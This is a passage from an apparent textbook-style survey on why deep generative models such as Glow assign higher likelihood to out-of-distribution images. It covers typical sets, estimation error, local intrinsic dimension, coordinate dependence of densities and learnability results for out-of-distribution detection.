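A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training photographs, yet the images it generates never look like house numbers. Both can be true because the likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of volume. A region of very high density holds almost no probability if its volume is small enough, and in thousands of dimensions volumes can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

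### The shell of a Gaussian

The simplest example is a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour image. Its log-density at a point $x$ is $-\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so it peaks at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values. Each averages 1, so the sum averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 3072} \approx 78$. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and practically every sample falls in a thin shell between radii 52 and 59. The log-density at the centre is $3072/2 = 1{,}536$ nats above that of a typical sample, a factor of $10^{667}$ in density.

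Samples still practically never come from near the centre, because that region has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. The density at half the shell's radius is only $10^{500}$ times higher than in the shell, which is far too little to offset the lost volume. A sample lands within that radius with probability below $10^{-420}$. Samples from the previous section's narrow Gaussian, which has half the standard deviation, concentrate at exactly this radius. The wide Gaussian therefore gives these outliers a higher likelihood than its own samples, even though it would practically never generate one.

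Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, saw a parallel in their earlier experiments. Of all the inputs they had tested on a FashionMNIST model, an all-black image had the highest density, but the model never generated one.

### The typicality test

Information theory has a name for the region where samples do fall. The typical set of a distribution $p$ contains the draws whose negative log-density comes close to the entropy $H(p)$. Strictly, it is a set of sequences. A sequence of $N$ independent draws is typical, for a small tolerance $\epsilon$, if

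$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H(p)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

As $N$ grows, the average converges to the entropy, so nearly all the probability ends up in the typical set. For a single draw from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the condition becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\big|d - \|x\|^2\big| \le \epsilon$, which describes a shell around radius $\sqrt{d}$. *SCOPED* (2025) still uses this shell to motivate its diffusion-based detector.

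A single Gaussian vector can be treated as a long sequence because its coordinates are independent, but the pixels of a photograph are dependent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) write in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that they know of proofs of such concentration only for log-concave distributions and stationary ergodic processes. Neither class describes natural images, so it is only a conjecture that photographs occupy a thin shell.

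Nalisnick and colleagues made this conjecture and built a test on it. The test flags a batch of $M$ inputs if their average negative log-likelihood is too far from the entropy in *either* direction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|.$$

Nobody can compute the entropy of a deep model exactly, so $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. Nalisnick and colleagues sampled 50 batches of the same size, with replacement, from held-out normal images and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$. The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged using Glow. The test flagged at most 2% of normal batches.

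| Trained on | Outliers | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging narrows the spread of the likelihoods without changing the difference between the two collections. But a deployed classifier usually has to accept or reject one input at a time, and its inputs don't arrive sorted into normal and foreign batches.

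Larger batches don't help the test if the outliers have the same average log-likelihood as the training data. When CIFAR-100 images were the outliers for a model of CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave nearly the same likelihoods to NotMNIST, a collection of letters in various fonts, as to FashionMNIST, and the test flagged 1% of batches of 25. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average over the CIFAR images was closer to $\hat H$ than the average over unseen faces.

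*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied the test to single images with a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10. The test's AUROC against SVHN was 79.0%, compared with 10.5% for the plain likelihood. Against CelebA it was 42.1%, worse than both guessing and the plain likelihood's 49.6%. The likelihoods of the CelebA faces were in the middle of the CIFAR-10 range and more tightly bunched, so the typical face was closer to the average CIFAR-10 likelihood than the typical CIFAR-10 image was.

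This result also bears on the conjecture. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension, and the log-density at the centre is 39 standard deviations above the average. The log-density of photographs varies far more. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images together, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. Those with the highest were photographs with plain backgrounds, which the typicality test flagged as the most anomalous of all. The high-density region therefore contains normal data, unlike the centre of the Gaussian.

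Nalisnick and colleagues also tested for the shell directly, by checking whether an image's latent vector lay at radius $\sqrt{d}$, as a draw from the flow's latent Gaussian would. With batches of 25 images, this check flagged 35% of the SVHN batches under the CIFAR-10 model and none of the MNIST batches under the FashionMNIST model, whereas the likelihood version flagged them all. They suggest that the likelihood version benefits from the volume term, which the latent check leaves out. If so, its success is little evidence about Gaussian shells.

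An input in the shell is not necessarily normal either. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vector that alternates between two numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its radius is exactly $\sqrt{d}$, but a standard Gaussian would practically never produce it.

### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set account and attribute the failures to the models. They first prove a limit on any detector that reduces each input to one score. Under a mild condition, some outlier distribution differs from the inlier distribution but produces exactly the same distribution of scores, so the detector does no better than chance. For a two-dimensional Gaussian scored by log-density, moving every sample onto the diagonal while keeping its distance from the centre produces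 one such outlier distribution. The typicality score fails on it too, because it depends on $x$ only through the log-density. Researchers therefore have to specify which outliers matter when they make claims about detection.

On the typical-set account, the outliers that matter, including house numbers, lie where the *true* distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs has a high density. That distribution must then be able to produce house numbers, however rarely, so the supports of the two distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, since nobody would expect the process behind CIFAR-10 to produce a cropped house number, even after infinitely many draws. They concede that the assumption of separate supports is untestable, and then describe two awkward consequences of overlap.

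One claim is that no detector could separate the two collections perfectly. Even when this is true, errors can be extremely rare. The wide and narrow Gaussians overlap everywhere, but a detector that flags any point within radius 38 makes an error less than once in $10^{100}$ inputs of either kind. The claim can also be false when the outliers lie on a set of lower dimension. For example, the samples on the diagonal lie inside the support of the two-dimensional Gaussian, but checking whether the two coordinates are equal separates them from it with probability 1.

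The other consequence is that a wrong model can detect outliers better than a perfect one. The best possible score is the ratio of the normal density $p$ to the outlier density $q$, so a model proportional to $p/q$ detects outliers better than $p$ itself. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a large Glow pretrained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples and used CelebA faces as the outliers. The smaller model fitted the samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its AUROC was 98% against 96% for the true density. This is consistent with the entropy identity, which implies that even a perfect model can rank outliers above normal data.

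Zhang and colleagues also object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin shows heads with probability 75%, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but it isn't typical, since typical sequences have about 75% heads. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is just as small and has slightly *more* probability. So the typical set's small size and high probability can't justify treating everything outside it as "out of distribution". This objection succeeds against typicality as a definition of the term, but typicality could still be defended more modestly, on the grounds that real outliers happen to have higher density than typical inputs. That would be an assumption about outliers, much as Bishop's rule relies on the assumption that they are spread evenly.

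If the supports are separate, the true density of every outlier is zero and a perfect model would detect them all, so the inversion must come from the model placing density in the wrong region. Zhang and colleagues show how small this error can be. Suppose the normal data are spread evenly over a million possible images and the outliers are 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of the probability onto the outliers gives each of them a probability of $10^{-6}$, and each normal image $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Every outlier now ranks above every normal image, yet the average log-likelihood of normal data has fallen by only 0.01 nats. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% is enough, and the log-likelihood falls by 0.0001 nats. Such a model still generates good images and has an excellent test likelihood.

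SVHN might be such a small set, because far fewer combinations of pixel values make a smooth image than a textured one. In the extreme case of a solid colour, one pixel determines all the others. Maximum-likelihood training also does little to correct the mistake, because it penalises a model heavily for giving a training image too little density but hardly at all for assigning some probability elsewhere.

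Zhang and colleagues then retrained a PixelCNN++ to give FashionMNIST a high likelihood and MNIST a low one. The AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. So PixelCNN++, like the flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained in this way, can represent a density without the inversion, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. On this view, a typicality test works when it does because it corrects for a known bias. The model gives simple images too high a likelihood, so a surprisingly high likelihood suggests that an image is out of distribution.

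### Two replies

Wang and colleagues had argued earlier that an inversion doesn't prove a model wrong. They fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 2% against SVHN, worse than the 16% of a PixelCNN++. Testing for likelihoods too far from the median in either direction raised these figures to 76% and 69% respectively. The inversion can therefore occur without a deep network, but a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so the result is equally consistent with estimation error.

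In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated its distribution as the true one, and drew 80,000 images from it to train a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's latent code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian. The VAE's own likelihood, computed as a lower bound, was higher for these outliers than for normal samples, so a model that ranked them below normal data would have been wrong. PixelCNN++ reproduced the VAE's ranking, and the energy-based model did so less clearly. But the outliers were built to lie inside the support of the VAE's distribution, so the experiment can't show that SVHN lies inside the support of CIFAR-10.

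Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that the supports are probably separate but dispute that poor fit causes the inversion. They replaced the normal test images with images generated by the model itself. The model is by definition the true distribution of these images, so it fits them perfectly, yet the inversion became worse. With SVHN as the outliers, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 6.3% for real photographs and 1.4% for its own samples. For a diffusion model, the AUROC fell from 6.4% to zero.

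This is good evidence that an inversion can occur without any mismatch between the model and the normal data. But the models don't fit their training distributions well, because their samples don't have the same spread of likelihoods as real test images. The clearest case is a flow trained on MNIST, which scored FashionMNIST images below real digits (AUROC 100%) but above generated digits (AUROC 0.7%). Kamkari and colleagues call the low scores of generated images an open question.

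### Density around sets of low dimension

The account that Kamkari and colleagues propose starts from the idea that images lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, report that published estimates for image collections are unanimous in putting this dimension orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. Data exactly on such a surface have no density in the ordinary sense, because the surface has no volume. A model with a density over the whole space can only approximate them by piling density up around the surface, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that numerically unstable likelihoods are then unavoidable. (A model can also pile up density on the right surface without learning how the data are distributed along it, an error known as manifold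 overfitting.)

How high the density gets depends on the dimension of the surface. Spread a share $w$ of the probability evenly over a flat set with $k$ dimensions and volume $V$, and add Gaussian noise of width $s$ in the remaining $d-k$ directions. The log-density on the set is

$$\ln p = \ln w - \ln V + (d-k)\left(\ln\frac{1}{s} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi\right).$$

For small $s$, the bracket is positive, so the density grows as the noise narrows. It grows faster for a set with fewer dimensions, because the narrowing noise concentrates the probability in more directions. Kamkari and colleagues use a general version of this relation, in which blurring a density with noise of width $s$ gives a log-density of $(k-d)\ln s$ plus a bounded term, where $k$ is the *local intrinsic dimension* at the point being evaluated.

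Suppose that, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the normal data fill a 30-dimensional set and the outliers fill a simpler 10-dimensional one, both of unit volume, with $s = 0.01$. The bracket equals $4.605 - 0.919 = 3.686$. The simpler set has 20 more squeezed directions, so if both sets held equal probability, its log-density would be $20 \times 3.686 \approx 74$ nats higher. If it held only $e^{-50}$ of the probability, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, its log-density would fall by 50 nats but still be 24 nats higher than that of the normal data. Drawing one outlier would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples. Giving up that much probability lowers the log-likelihood of each normal image by $2 \times 10^{-22}$ nats, which is too small to affect any training procedure.

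Which set ranks first depends on the noise width. At $s = 0.1$, the simpler set's advantage is only 28 nats, too small to offset the 50 nats, so normal data rank first. Below about $s = 0.033$, the simpler set ranks first.

This relation also explains why the inversion occurs in only one direction. Outliers on a set with *more* dimensions than the normal data could reach the same density only by holding a large share of the probability, and then the model would generate them. The formula explains how a spike in density can contain almost no probability, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on photographs puts any density on house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues attribute this to the local shortcuts described in the previous section, which raise the density of images whose neighbouring pixels predict each other well, whatever the images show.

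### Adding local dimension to the test

Kamkari and colleagues' detector accepts an input as normal only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension both exceed their thresholds. A low likelihood indicates an ordinary outlier, while a high likelihood with a low dimension indicates a density spike that contains almost no probability.

For a flow, the dimension can be estimated from the Jacobian of the map from latent vector to image. Its singular values measure how far the image moves when the latent vector takes a small step in each of $d$ perpendicular directions. Directions in which the image barely moves don't count, so the estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off. For a diffusion model, the estimate comes from adding a little noise to the image many times and using the network to compute the direction back towards the data each time. These directions are roughly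 perpendicular to the surface near which the data lie, so the number of independent ones is the dimension of the whole image space minus that of the surface.

The table gives their AUROCs for real test images.

| Model | Normal data | Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% |
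| Flow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 56.2% |
| Flow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| Diffusion | CelebA | SVHN | 8.7% | 74.7% |

The improvement on SVHN and MNIST is large, and it persists when the model's own samples replace the real images. The CIFAR-10 flow then scores 95.0% against SVHN, and the diffusion model scores 98.7%. This supports the geometric account, because poor fit can't affect the comparison.

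These figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance, however. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the AUROC in the table uses the best pair for each rate, which can't be found without the outliers. A very low dimension threshold reduces the test to a plain likelihood test, so by this measure the combination can never do worse than likelihood alone. For the flow, dimension alone scored 93.6% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 1.4% on the reverse, so in each direction nearly all of the detection comes from one of the two thresholds. A user who doesn't know which kind of outlier to expect has to set both and accept the false alarms from both.

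The results also depend on the cut-off for the singular values. Kamkari and colleagues choose it so that the average estimate for training images matches that of a standard nearest-neighbour method. With a fixed cut-off of $10^{-10}$ instead, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 73.0%.

The test also requires a lot of computation, because it needs the singular values of the Jacobian for every input. For an image with 3,072 values, the Jacobian has over nine million entries. The diffusion version needs more noisy copies than there are dimensions, so it takes at least 3,073 passes through the network per image. Bomatter and colleagues consider the full Jacobian manageable for tightly constrained designs such as Glow but too computationally demanding for modern flow-matching models, and they left the method out of their comparison.

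### Which observations would tell the accounts apart

All the accounts predict that models never generate house numbers, so the fact that they don't can't help us choose between the accounts. It is also weak evidence of how improbable house numbers are under the model. A million samples without a house number would show only that the probability is likely below three in a million, a bound far larger than $e^{-50}$.

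The fact that newer models still show the inversion is hardly more informative. Bomatter's 2026 flow-matching model ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, but estimation error could still be the cause, because an error that lowers test log-likelihood by a hundredth of a nat or less can remain however many times test likelihood improves. A better experiment would repeat the one with the VAE, using a known distribution and outliers that the distribution definitely can't produce. If a model trained on samples from that distribution still ranked the outliers first, a high true density could not be the reason. If the inversion then faded as the training set grew, estimation error would be the natural explanation.

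The geometric account makes the most specific prediction, that outliers with a higher likelihood than normal data should have a lower local dimension. Some results fit this poorly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 ranks CelebA faces slightly above its normal data by likelihood, and using local dimension alongside likelihood raises the AUROC only to 65.5%. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, the AUROC rises from 39.4% to 59.6%. Either these outliers aren't much simpler than the normal data and something else raises their likelihood, or the estimates of dimension are too rough. Kamkari and colleagues recovered the right dimension for artificial data with 50 to 200 true dimensions in a space of 800, but they acknowledge that on images their diffusion-based estimates differ greatly from those of established methods. Testing a model on artificial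 outliers with the same known dimension as its training data would separate the two possibilities. If the model still gave the outliers a higher likelihood, low dimension could not be the cause.

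## Why an exact density does not settle what is anomalous

If a model's density were exactly right, estimation error could not explain why it ranks outliers above normal data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even then, a threshold on density would lack a justification. They argue that whether something is an anomaly depends on the thing itself, so the answer shouldn't change when someone describes it in different coordinates. Density does change with the coordinates, so a threshold on even the true density works only if the chosen coordinates happen to suit the task, an assumption that users of density detectors rarely state.

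The first premise comes from an analogy with classification. A classifier that picks out points outside the unit circle tests whether $x^2 + y^2 > 1$ in Cartesian coordinates $(x, y)$ or whether $r > 1$ in polar coordinates $(r, \phi)$, and gives the same answers either way. In general, if an invertible function $f$ converts one description into another and $c$ is a perfect classifier for the first, then converting back and applying $c$ gives a perfect classifier for the second. Le Lan and Dinh require that, with unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous invertible change of coordinates should affect the result of anomaly detection either. They accept that a good choice of coordinates helps a network learn from limited data, but this advantage should vanish as the data grow.

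### How a change of scale reverses a ranking

The second premise is the change-of-variables formula already used for flows. Without the logarithms, and with $z = f(x)$, it is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

When $f$ only shifts and rescales, as in a conversion from metres to centimetres, the determinant is the same everywhere and the ranking stays the same, but the ranking can change when $f$ stretches some regions more than others.

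Suppose the time $t$ between two faults in a machine, in hours, has density $e^{-t}$. The density is 0.905 at six minutes ($t = 0.1$) and 0.368 at one hour, so the shorter wait looks more normal. An engineer who records $z = \ln t$ instead has the same information, but the density of $z$ is $e^{-t}$ divided by $dz/dt = 1/t$, or $t e^{-t}$. This is 0.090 at six minutes and still 0.368 at one hour, so the longer wait now looks more normal.

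At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that measures waits in hours flags those longer than 3 hours. A detector that measures them in log-hours flags those shorter than about two and a half minutes or longer than about 4 hours 46 minutes. Both detectors use the exact distribution, but only the first flags a four-hour wait and only the second flags a one-minute wait.

Particle physicists face this choice with the masses of jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. These masses span such a wide range that analysts often take their logarithms. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) used a normalising flow to select the 1% of simulated collisions with the lowest density, once from the masses of two jets and once from their logarithms. The two selections overlapped on only about 20% of events. Some of that difference could be estimation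 error, since the true densities are unknown.

For images, *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* converts twenty CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The conversion adds between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph. An equal shift for every image would leave the ranking alone, but these shifts differ by up to 1.58 bits, more than the 1.08 bits by which Nalisnick's Glow favours SVHN over CIFAR-10. If all values run from 0 to 1, the conversion multiplies the density of a pixel with brightness $V$ and saturation $S$ by $6V^2S$, so dark and colourless pixels lose the most. The twenty images all come from CIFAR-10, however, so the figures don't show whether SVHN would keep its lead. (The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters is the same in both colour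 systems, because the conversion factor doesn't depend on the parameters.)

### Coordinates that make every density equal

Some maps give every point the same density, which removes the ranking altogether. For the waiting times, let $u = 1 - e^{-t}$, the share of waits shorter than $t$. Its derivative, $e^{-t}$, equals the density of $t$, so $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The cumulative distribution function does this for any one-dimensional distribution with a positive density.

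The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement extends the idea to many dimensions, one coordinate at a time:

$$u_d = P(X_d \le x_d \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{d-1}).$$

Each $u_d$ depends only on the first $d$ coordinates, so the Jacobian is triangular and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Those entries are the conditional densities $p(x_d \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{d-1})$, whose product is $p(x)$. The transformed density is $p(x)$ divided by this determinant, so it equals 1 at every point of the unit cube. The construction requires $p(x)$ to be positive throughout a convex region.

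The log-density is 0 everywhere in these coordinates, so a density threshold can't distinguish between inputs. The typicality test fails too, because the entropy is also 0 and every batch therefore scores exactly 0. Yet the map is invertible, so the new coordinates contain all the information in the old ones.

Le Lan and Dinh also show how to produce any ranking at all. Let $s(x)$ be a continuous score that never falls below some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace that one with

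$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1, \ldots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \ldots, x_{D-1}, t)}\,dt.$$

The map stretches space by a factor of $p/s$ at each point, so it changes the original density $p$ to $p \div (p/s) = s$. For a small colour image, the map can do this by changing only one of the 3,072 values.

Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't remove this freedom. A flow maps images to a standard Gaussian, but this doesn't determine which images belong in the Gaussian's sparse regions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a continuous bijection can swap the densities of any two interior points while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. They first make the distribution uniform, then rotate a ball around the midpoint of the two points. The angle of rotation is a half turn at the two points' distance from the midpoint and decreases to zero at the edge of the ball.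 The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first step restores the original distribution with the two points exchanged.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that typicality also depends on which statistic is used to measure it. Samples from a standard Gaussian lie near the shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and their coordinates average close to 0. The origin is therefore highly atypical in length but typical in average. A vector of ones has a typical length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$, but in 3,072 dimensions its average is about 55 standard deviations from 0.

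### Whether pixels are arbitrary coordinates

Nobody stores photographs in Knothe–Rosenblatt coordinates, and a defender of density detectors can reply that pixels or expert-chosen features are not arbitrary. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected an earlier version of Le Lan and Dinh's paper mainly because they disagreed with the invariance principle. A commentary from appliedAI TransferLab agrees with the reviewers and gives an example.

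Suppose some scientists know that the state of a particle is uniform between 0 and 1, except in one of $n$ equal intervals, where the density is half that of the others. They want to find this interval, but they can only compare two particles and see which has the higher state. For each particle, they record the share of other particles with a lower state. This share is the cumulative distribution function, so the records are uniform wherever the sparse interval lies, and the scientists can't locate it even with unlimited data. A method that ignores the choice of coordinates would have the same problem with every dataset. Detectors that learn only from normal data therefore can't satisfy the invariance principle.

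This is a good objection to the principle, but it doesn't show that the detectors work. If the coordinates have to encode what counts as anomalous, someone has to check that they do. Le Lan and Dinh ask for much the same when they call for explicit prior knowledge. They also note that pixel values reflect decisions made for other purposes, such as tuning a camera's sensor or resizing an image.

The paper's example shows that even a perfect density over colours can fail to identify the pixels that look anomalous to a person. In an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The near-black colours fill a cube of side 10 in colour space, and the white and grey colours each fill a cube of side 1. White and near-black both have a density of about 0.001, because white is a thousand times rarer but occupies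 a thousandth of the volume. Grey has a density of 0.0001. A threshold between these two densities therefore flags the barely visible grey pixels but not the conspicuous white ones.

Autoregressive models with discrete outputs avoid the change-of-variables formula, because relabelling an outcome doesn't change its probability. But the probabilities still depend on which outcomes are grouped together. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats each make up half of it and all breeds within a species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model of breeds therefore gives every dog a hundredth of the probability of any cat, while a model of species gives them equal probability. The species model is better for a user who wants to detect aeroplanes.

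The argument does not apply when the distributions have separate supports, as Zhang and colleagues assume, because a density of zero stays zero in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive everywhere, arguing that even slight Gaussian noise would make the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap.

### When ranking by density is optimal

Bishop's threshold rule is optimal if outliers are spread evenly, which here means uniform in the chosen coordinates. Järve and colleagues extend Bishop's argument and prove that no other ranking then has a higher AUROC. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about deciding between two known distributions. Let $p$ be the density of normal data and $q$ the density of outliers. According to the lemma, a detector catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false-alarm rate if it ranks inputs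 by

$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Flagging a small region causes false alarms in proportion to $p$ and catches outliers in proportion to $q$. If the false-alarm rate is limited, a detector should therefore flag the regions with the highest $q/p$ first.

If $q$ is constant wherever normal data occur, $r(x)$ rises as $p(x)$ falls, so ranking by density achieves this optimum. The share of outliers, $\alpha$, makes no difference to the order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is an outlier is

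$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{r(x)}},$$

which increases with $r(x)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Uniform outliers are sufficient for this result but not necessary. Ranking by density is optimal whenever $r$ is a decreasing function of $p$ alone. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, this holds when the narrow one supplies the normal data, because $r$ grows with distance from the centre while $p$ falls. If the wide one supplies the normal data instead, $r$ and $p$ both fall with distance, so ranking by density gives exactly the reverse of the best order.

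Outliers that lie to one side of the normal data give an intermediate result. Li and colleagues consider one-dimensional normal data with mean 0 and outliers with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. The likelihood ratio ranks them by $x$ itself and reaches 92.1%. A Gaussian model whose mean is far to the left fits the normal data very poorly, but it produces nearly the same ranking as the likelihood ratio.

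### The outliers implied by a choice of coordinates

Suppose outliers are uniform in the coordinates $z = f(x)$, with density $c$. In the original coordinates, their density is $q(x) = c\,|\det \partial f(x)/\partial x|$. Substituting this into the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_Z(f(x)) = c\,\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Thresholding the density in the new coordinates is therefore the optimal test against outliers with density $q$, so choosing coordinates amounts to choosing an outlier distribution.

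For the waiting times, working in hours amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over the hours. Working in log-hours amounts to assuming that their density is proportional to $1/t$, so an outlier is as likely to fall between one and ten minutes as between one and ten hours. That is why only the log-hours detector flags a one-minute wait. Both assumptions need a limited range, since no uniform distribution covers an infinite line. Using the cumulative distribution function as the coordinate amounts to assuming that outliers have the same distribution as normal data ($q = p$), in which case no detector can do better than guessing.

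For pixels, a uniform $q$ means that every colour value is an independent random number from 0 to 255, so the images look like television static. A threshold on the true pixel density is the optimal detector for static, and even Glow's imperfect density detects it easily. Images of house numbers make up a negligible part of this outlier distribution. Pixel coordinates imply outliers that most users don't worry about, even though pixels may be a natural way to store an image.

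appliedAI TransferLab lists the usual assumptions behind density scoring: outliers overlap little with normal data, are rare, and are not too concentrated in space. SVHN probably violates the last of these, given how simple its images are.

Järve and colleagues use the features of a trained classifier as coordinates in their experiments, and they conjecture that some change of coordinates can always make the outliers uniform. Applying the Knothe–Rosenblatt map to the outliers rather than the normal data would do this whenever the map's conditions hold. But constructing that map requires knowing the outlier distribution, and anyone who knew that distribution could compute $q/p$ directly.

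The ratio doesn't depend on coordinates, because the same determinant appears in both $p$ and $q$ and cancels. Kasieczka and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional Gaussians, with normal data centred on 0 and outliers on 1 in each dimension. A normalising flow detected the outliers reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed after the cumulative distribution function had made the normal data uniform. After the map $\tanh(x+2)$, which compresses large values and so raises the density where the outliers lie, the flow ranked outliers as more normal than the normal data. A classifier trained to distinguish normal data from a mixture with 10% outliers estimates a likelihood ratio, and it performed equally well in all three coordinate systems. Unlike a density detector, it needs a sample that contains outliers.

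### What normal data alone cannot teach

Better algorithms and more normal data can't remove the need for such assumptions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove this for a broad class of problems. They consider a family of situations, each with its own distribution of normal data, distribution of outliers and share of outliers among the test inputs. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled normal examples and picks a rule from a fixed set $H$. A rule either assigns an input to a known class or flags it. If $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of rule $h$ in situation $D$, detection is *learnable* when some algorithm satisfies

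$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every situation in the family, with the same sequence $\varepsilon(n)$ throughout.

If the family contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any $H$ with at least two rules that flag different inputs. For example, outliers may have exactly the same distribution as normal data. The best rule then accepts everything if outliers are rare and flags everything if they are the majority. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

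This illustration relies on the share of outliers being unknown, but that share doesn't affect AUROC. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection over all situations is also not learnable under AUROC if the available scoring functions include two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Densities in hours and in log-hours are two such functions.

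Both theorems allow normal data and outliers to overlap. Ruling out overlap does not make detection learnable if $H$ meets three conditions, as Fang and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper:

- for every possible input, some rule in $H$ flags it;
- $H$ has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way;
- there is no finite limit on how many different inputs a rule in $H$ can accept.

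Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, out-of-distribution detection when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible 32 × 32 colour images. A detector that flags every image not in its training set would succeed with enough data, but in the worst case it would need about that many training images.

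Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, drop the restrictions on $H$ and let the required number of examples depend on the distributions. Even then, the absence of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. It becomes learnable if outliers are always more than a known distance $\tau$ from the region of normal data. The detector can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example, because no outlier can be that close. The accepted region gradually covers the normal data as training examples are added.

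If normal data and outliers don't overlap, a smoothness condition can replace the gap. It is enough that the density of one of them satisfies $|p(x) - p(y)| \le C\|x-y\|^a$ for known positive constants $C$ and $a$, which limits how steeply that density can change. Both the gap and the smoothness condition depend on the coordinates, since a nonlinear map can narrow a gap or make a density steeper. A continuous invertible map with a continuous inverse never makes separate normal data and outliers overlap, but the absence of overlap is too weak an assumption on its own.

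## Training a density to be low on outliers, compared with training a classifier to be unsure

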